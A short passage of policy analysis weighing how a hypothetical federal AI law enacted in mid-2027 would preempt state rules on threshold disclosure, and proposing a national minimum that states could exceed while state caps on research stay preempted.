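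If Congress enacted the draft in mid-2027, states couldn't correct a weak federal threshold rule for three years, until mid-2030. Only Congress or the Commerce Department could do so sooner. Congress could reduce that risk by setting a national minimum for threshold disclosure and letting states require more. It could still preempt state caps on research, where conflicting rules would do the most damage. Developers would have to follow some additional state requirements, but they could meet most of them by adding pages to one framework.
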